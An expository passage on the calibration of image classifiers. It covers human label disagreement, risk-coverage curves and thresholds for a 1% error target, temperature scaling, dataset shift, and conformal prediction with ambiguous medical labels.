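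Training experiments give further evidence that the votes contain information about individual photographs. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained ResNet-18 networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10H photographs and tested them on the other 2,000. The rank correlation between the networks' uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.39 after training on each photograph's own votes, 0.29 after training on majority labels and 0.21 after training with uniform smoothing. If the dissenting votes were all random, they could not have taught a network which photographs are disputed. Recalibration with a single temperature cannot use this information, which is why uniform smoothing can do nearly as well as real votes in recalibration but much worse in training.

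Slips may still affect the temperature out of proportion to their number. In the derivative, each vote is weighted by the raw output of the class it names. For the photograph with raw outputs of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship, moving one vote in 50 from cat to dog lowers the target average by 0.04, and moving it to ship lowers the average by 0.08. A mistaken vote for an implausible class therefore raises the temperature more than a vote for a plausible alternative. Slips could account for less than half of the ECE gap but more than half of the temperature's rise from 2.03 to 3.18.

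They also make disagreement look more widespread than it is. Singh and Pakrashi report that on 50.4% of the photographs, all eight of their networks gave the same answer while people disagreed. They describe this as ambiguity that the networks miss. But a photograph counts as disputed if even one person in 51 dissents. If each person slipped 1% of the time, that would happen on 40% of clear photographs. Most of the networks got only 8 of these 5,044 photographs wrong, which also suggests that most of the photographs are easy.

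The gap on drawn labels probably has a mix of causes. At least half of it comes from votes that depend on the picture, and random slips may account for much of the rest. But the votes that depend on the picture may not all reflect ambiguity. A label is ambiguous only if careful people disagree. Someone in a hurry can mistake a clear deer for a horse and would correct the answer after a second look.

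### Data that would decide between them

Existing data may help separate ambiguity from misclicks. TensorFlow's catalogue page for CIFAR-10H lists an annotator number and a reaction time for each judgement. Researchers could use the annotator numbers to estimate how often each person misclicks on photographs where nearly everyone else agrees. If most of the dissenting votes on those photographs come from a few people, or from unusually fast or slow responses, and are spread evenly over the nine other classes, they are probably careless clicks. Researchers could then remove those people's votes and fit the temperature again. Ambiguity would be the more likely explanation if the temperature stayed near 3.2, and misclicks if it fell towards 2.0.

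Reaction times can't reliably separate hasty votes from real doubt, because some people are quick and certain about a picture that others see differently. Telling them apart would take a new experiment in which people who voted against the majority see the same photograph again, without time pressure or knowledge of the other votes, and either confirm or change their answer. Baan and colleagues call separating real disagreement from noise an important open challenge. The problem affects their item-by-item measures as much as ECE on drawn labels, since both treat every recorded vote as a sincere judgement.

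## What confidence scores can be trusted for on harder tasks

A confidence score is mainly useful for deciding which answers to accept. A hospital might let a classifier handle the images where its confidence passes a threshold and send the rest to a doctor. This is safe only if few of the accepted answers are wrong, and a low ECE doesn't guarantee that.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among accepted images at every possible confidence threshold. This error rate is the selective risk, or 1 minus selective accuracy. The curve is computed by accepting the test images one at a time, from highest confidence to lowest, and recording the selective risk at each step. If confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, few of the first images accepted are errors, and the curve stays near zero until coverage, the share of images accepted, is high.

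*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to pick a point on the curve. A hospital that tolerates at most 1% errors can look for the threshold that gives the highest coverage within that limit. If its doctors have time to review only a fifth of the images, it can instead fix coverage at 80% and look for the lowest error rate.

*Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) plots results for a convolutional network that made no errors on roughly the 90% of MNIST digits it classified most confidently.

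*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real curves of accuracy against coverage, the share of images for which the network's answer is accepted, with an ideal curve in which all correct answers are accepted before any wrong one. In the ideal case, a network with 85% accuracy could cover 85% of the images without an error, or 86% (0.85/0.99) with an error rate of 1%. Real networks cover much less at the same error rates.

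### Choosing a threshold for a 1% error target

Suppose one network classifies 10,000 labelled digits and another classifies 10,000 labelled photographs. These invented results show the coverage and the error rate among accepted images at several thresholds:

| Threshold | Digits: coverage | Digits: error | Photographs: coverage | Photographs: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 80% | 0.05% | 40% | 0.8% |
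| 0.99 | 90% | 0.2% | 60% | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.5% | 70% | 3.6% |
| 0.80 | 98% | 0.9% | 80% | 6.3% |
| None | 100% | 1.8% | 100% | 15% |

For the digits, 0.80 is the best of these thresholds, because it accepts 98% of them and keeps the error rate just under 1%. The same threshold accepts 8,000 photographs, of which 500 are misclassified, about six times the target rate of 1%. Meeting the target on the photographs requires a threshold of 0.999, which leaves 60% of them for a person to check.

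Overconfidence explains only part of this failure. The error rate among a calibrated network's accepted answers is 1 minus their average confidence. Nearly all the accepted digits have a confidence close to 1, but a quarter of the accepted photographs have a confidence between 0.80 and 0.99. If the photograph network were calibrated and gave the same confidences, about 170 of its 8,000 accepted answers (2%) would still be wrong. Recalibration alone would not make the digit threshold safe for photographs.

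A calibrated network would get no more than about 1% of its answers wrong when its confidence is above 0.99, but Shahnazari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network got up to 10% of those answers wrong.

A threshold can also meet the target on the calibration images by luck. The 4,000 photographs above 0.999 include 32 errors, but a group of that size with a true error rate of 1% would have 32 or fewer about 11% of the time. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) therefore uses the binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, and chooses the threshold by that limit.

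The calculation is simplest for a threshold that somebody fixed in advance and that accepts $n$ calibration images without a single error. If the true error rate were 1% or more, the chance of such a clean result would be at most $0.99^n$. Bringing this chance down to 0.001 takes 688 images:

$$0.99^{n} \le 0.001 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\log 0.001}{\log 0.99} \approx 687.3.$$

Choosing among several thresholds requires a stricter limit, since each of them could pass by luck.

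Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on CIFAR-10 with a network that classified 93.54% of the validation images correctly. They used half of these images to choose confidence thresholds and the other half to test them, allowing a 0.001 probability that the error rate would exceed the limit. For every target error rate they tried, the test error rate stayed below the limit.

Such a guarantee applies only to new images of the same kind as the calibration images. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser-based object detection, adds that the guarantee holds on average over the new images, not for every subset of them.

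### Why recalibration hardly helps to find errors

Recalibration changes what a confidence threshold means but has little effect on how images rank by confidence. If a method adjusts every confidence score without changing the order, the most confident 80% of images stay the same, and so does their error rate.

Temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence, because each confidence depends on all the raw outputs. Suppose that on one image the top class's raw output is 2 above that of its nearest rival and far above the other eight. On a second image, it is 4.3 above all nine rivals. The confidences are 0.88 and 0.89. At a temperature of 2 they become 0.73 and 0.49, so the first image now ranks higher.

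Such changes matter little in practice. Rabanser and Papernot tested three network designs on CIFAR-100 and found that temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but barely changed the distance from the ideal curve. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most. *ShiftGuard* (2026) notes that simple confidence scores have repeatedly proved hard to beat in large comparisons once a classifier is well trained.

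Rabanser and Papernot attribute the distance from the ideal curve to five sources: unpredictable labels, a model too weak for the task, a poor ranking, small samples, and imperfect training or changed data. The list is useful, but their bound is wrong as printed. Suppose each image has a 10% chance of having label 1, whatever it shows, and a network always answers 1. At 10% coverage, its accuracy is 0.9 below the ideal curve, but the terms of the bound add up to only 0.1. The bound fails because its term for a weak model compares the network's chance of being right with the probability of label 1. Here the two are equal, so the term is zero.

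They also tested a CIFAR-10 network on the photographs that the CIFAR-10N workers labelled least consistently. Selective accuracy was lower on these photographs, though they may also be harder to recognise.

### A method aimed at confident errors

Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, try to lower confidence specifically on wrong answers. They compare each test image with similar calibration images and sort the predictions into probably right and probably wrong groups. They recalibrate the probably right group with ordinary isotonic regression. They deliberately lower confidence in the probably wrong group, which raises ECE.

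A prediction is accepted if the entropy of its probabilities is below a threshold, so low entropy takes the place of high confidence. The table gives results for a large pretrained ResNet on CIFAR-10. Confident errors are wrong predictions that were accepted, given as a share of all predictions.

| Method | Entropy threshold | Coverage | Confident errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 0.4 | 83.1% | 2.64% | 0.5% |
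| Two groups | 0.4 | 78.4% | 1.74% | 3.6% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.3 | 74.1% | 1.14% | 0.5% |

At a threshold of 0.4, the two-group method made a third fewer confident errors, mostly because it accepted fewer answers. Isotonic regression with a slightly stricter threshold would have done nearly as well. A straight line between its two results gives about 1.85% confident errors at 78.4% coverage.

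The largest improvement that Gharoun and colleagues highlight at this threshold is a drop in confident errors from 6.7% to 2.4% on a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes. This improvement also shrinks at equal coverage, where isotonic regression would have made about 2.9% confident errors. The method may separate right answers from wrong ones slightly better on this dataset, but comparing whole risk-coverage curves would be a fairer test than comparing results at one threshold.

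### Calibration on one dataset says little about another

People often choose a network design by its results on standard benchmarks. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, tested whether this works for calibration. They measured the ECE of 117,702 convolutional networks, which were 39,234 designs each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, a subset of ImageNet with 120 classes and very small images.

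When 6,466 of the designs were ranked by ECE on each dataset, the CIFAR-10 ranking had little correlation with the CIFAR-100 ranking and none with the ImageNet16-120 ranking. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 rankings were negatively correlated. The rankings on the two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, were somewhat more correlated with each other.

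Size also had different effects. On CIFAR-10, calibration got worse and then better as networks grew, while on ImageNet16-120 it got worse.

Part of the disagreement may be chance. Many designs probably have almost the same ECE on CIFAR-10, so small random differences could reorder them. Either way, a design with an unusually low ECE on CIFAR-10 may not be well calibrated on a harder dataset. Even on CIFAR-10, a design's ECE before temperature scaling hardly predicted its ECE afterwards.

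### Underconfident networks on ImageNet

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models on ImageNet and found that some of the newest and most accurate, including vision transformers, were also among the best calibrated. Guo and colleagues' 2017 results had suggested instead that larger and more accurate networks would be increasingly overconfident. Within most model families in the 2021 comparison, the larger models had a somewhat higher ECE after temperature scaling but made fewer errors.

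More training data did not explain the improvement. Minderer and colleagues compared ResNets pretrained on between 1.3 million and 300 million images. Larger datasets raised accuracy, but one network's ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with both the smallest and the largest dataset.

Four years later, *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer networks were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, classified 86.2% of ImageNet test images correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. An older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

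If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was 0.862 − 0.094, or about 0.77. Its ECE of 0.094 is higher than the 0.067 of Shahnazari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, but ConvNeXt is right more often than its confidence indicates, so a threshold of 0.99 would mainly reject too many correct answers.

The newer networks are underconfident on ImageNet, even though it is harder than CIFAR-10 and many of its photographs contain objects from several classes. A hard dataset with ambiguous images therefore doesn't have to make a network overconfident. Hekler and colleagues suggest design, extensive pretraining and strong regularization as possible reasons for the underconfidence, but the six networks they compared differ in all three, so they did not establish the cause.

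The ImageNet pattern did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues also trained networks on breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays, skin lesion images and retinal scans. On all four datasets, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the design was old or new.

### When new images differ from the calibration images

A deployed classifier often receives images that differ from those used to calibrate it, for example because a hospital has bought a new scanner. This dataset shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which makes an overconfident network more overconfident but can bring an underconfident one closer to calibration.

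Hekler and colleagues saw both effects on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, fog and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. As severity increased, ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones.

Recalibrating an underconfident network on clean images can worsen its calibration on shifted ones. Suppose a network has 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence on clean images, and temperature scaling raises its confidence to 86%. If a shift lowers accuracy by 20 points and confidence by 10, the original network has 66% accuracy and 67% confidence, while the recalibrated one has the same accuracy but 76% confidence. Hekler and colleagues measured this kind of reversal in EVA, one of the newer networks, where temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth.

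Artificial corruptions may not resemble real changes, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* The shifts included mammograms from new scanners, tissue samples with different staining, and photos from wildlife cameras in new places. Models that started from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Combining several models also improved calibration, especially when the researchers recalibrated each one first.

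For single models, the most effective correction was to add unrelated images to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary calibration images. This improved calibration on shifted data, even for medical scans, but often worsened it on ordinary test images. Both results make sense if the textures mainly lower confidence on all images. Adding textures often made combined models worse.

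Accuracy estimates made without labelling any of the new images are not precise enough to replace a direct check. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, used a second, broadly trained model as a reference. On shifted versions of datasets from MNIST to ImageNet, their estimates were off by an average of 6.53 percentage points, compared with 6.72 for the next best method. Estimates with errors that large are too imprecise for a 1% target.

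### When medical experts disagree

In medicine, specialists may disagree even after examining a case carefully, and the definitive test may be too invasive or expensive. In such cases, a classifier can show several possible diagnoses instead of one.

Conformal prediction chooses a set of classes to show for each case. To include the recorded label at least 73% of the time, it takes the probability that the classifier gave to the recorded label of each calibration case and finds a threshold that about 73% of these probabilities reach. For a new case, it shows every class whose probability is at least that threshold. If new cases resemble the calibration cases, the sets meet the 73% target on average, even when the classifier is badly calibrated.

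The guarantee applies to the kind of label used in calibration. Suppose 50% of expert opinion on a rash favours eczema, 30% psoriasis and 20% a fungal infection. A set that contains only eczema includes the voted label but leaves out half of the expert opinion.

Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured this effect on 1,949 skin cases with 419 possible conditions. Dermatologists had ranked the conditions they found plausible, and the researchers combined the rankings to give each condition a share of the experts' opinion. They set the target at 73% to match how often the voted label was among the classifier's top three answers. Prediction sets calibrated on voted labels met this target for voted labels but contained only 62% of the experts' opinion. Some sets left out conditions as serious as melanoma, even though experts had listed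 them.

Stutz and colleagues corrected this by randomly drawing ten labels for each calibration case in proportion to the experts' shares. The sets then contained 73% of expert opinion on average, but grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. As in temperature fitting, one randomly drawn label per case is enough for a valid correction. Drawing more makes the result less variable but weakens the proven guarantee. With a 73% target, the guarantee falls to 46%, although the measured value stays near 73%. Another version of their method nearly restores the guarantee but needs more calibration data.

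Neither version guarantees a good set for every patient. The 73% is an average over cases, so the sets could do well on common rashes and badly on rare cancers.

### Checks before relying on confidence

Any report of ECE should include the error rate, because it limits how large overconfidence can be. It should also include average confidence minus accuracy, which distinguishes an underconfident network like ConvNeXt from an overconfident one.

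Anyone using a threshold should measure selective accuracy and coverage on labelled images from where the classifier will be used, and repeat the measurement when the camera, the patients or the task change. A few hundred images are usually too few for a 1% error target. Even if the classifier makes no errors on 300 accepted images, there is only about 95% certainty that its true error rate on such images is below 1%.

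Results also need to be broken down by class. If ten classes make up equal shares of the accepted answers, an overall error rate of 1% could mean 5.5% for cats and 0.5% for every other class. For setting thresholds, it is most useful to group results by predicted class, because the true class of a new image is unknown. Each class then needs enough calibration images of its own, and for rare classes it may be safer to have a person review every prediction.

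A random sample of the calibration set should have at least two independent labels per image, so that methods such as higher-order calibration can separate ambiguity from poor learning. If people relabel only the images the network gets wrong, nobody can tell whether they disagree more on those images than on the rest.

If people still disagree about an image after looking carefully, the classifier should show several classes or defer to a person. Deferring helps most when that person has more information, such as a larger photograph, the patient's history or a biopsy. A doctor who has only the same blurred picture may have to guess. Rabanser and Papernot recommend repeated labels for this source of error, but collecting more labels can only correct wrong ones and measure disagreement, not add detail to the picture.

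When people agree on an image's label but the network gets it wrong, the remedy is more training images of that kind or a better model. For example, a network that misclassifies an airplane photographed from inside the cockpit needs more cockpit photographs. Until the network learns to classify such images, a person can easily correct its errors if its confidence is low enough for the images to be sent for review.
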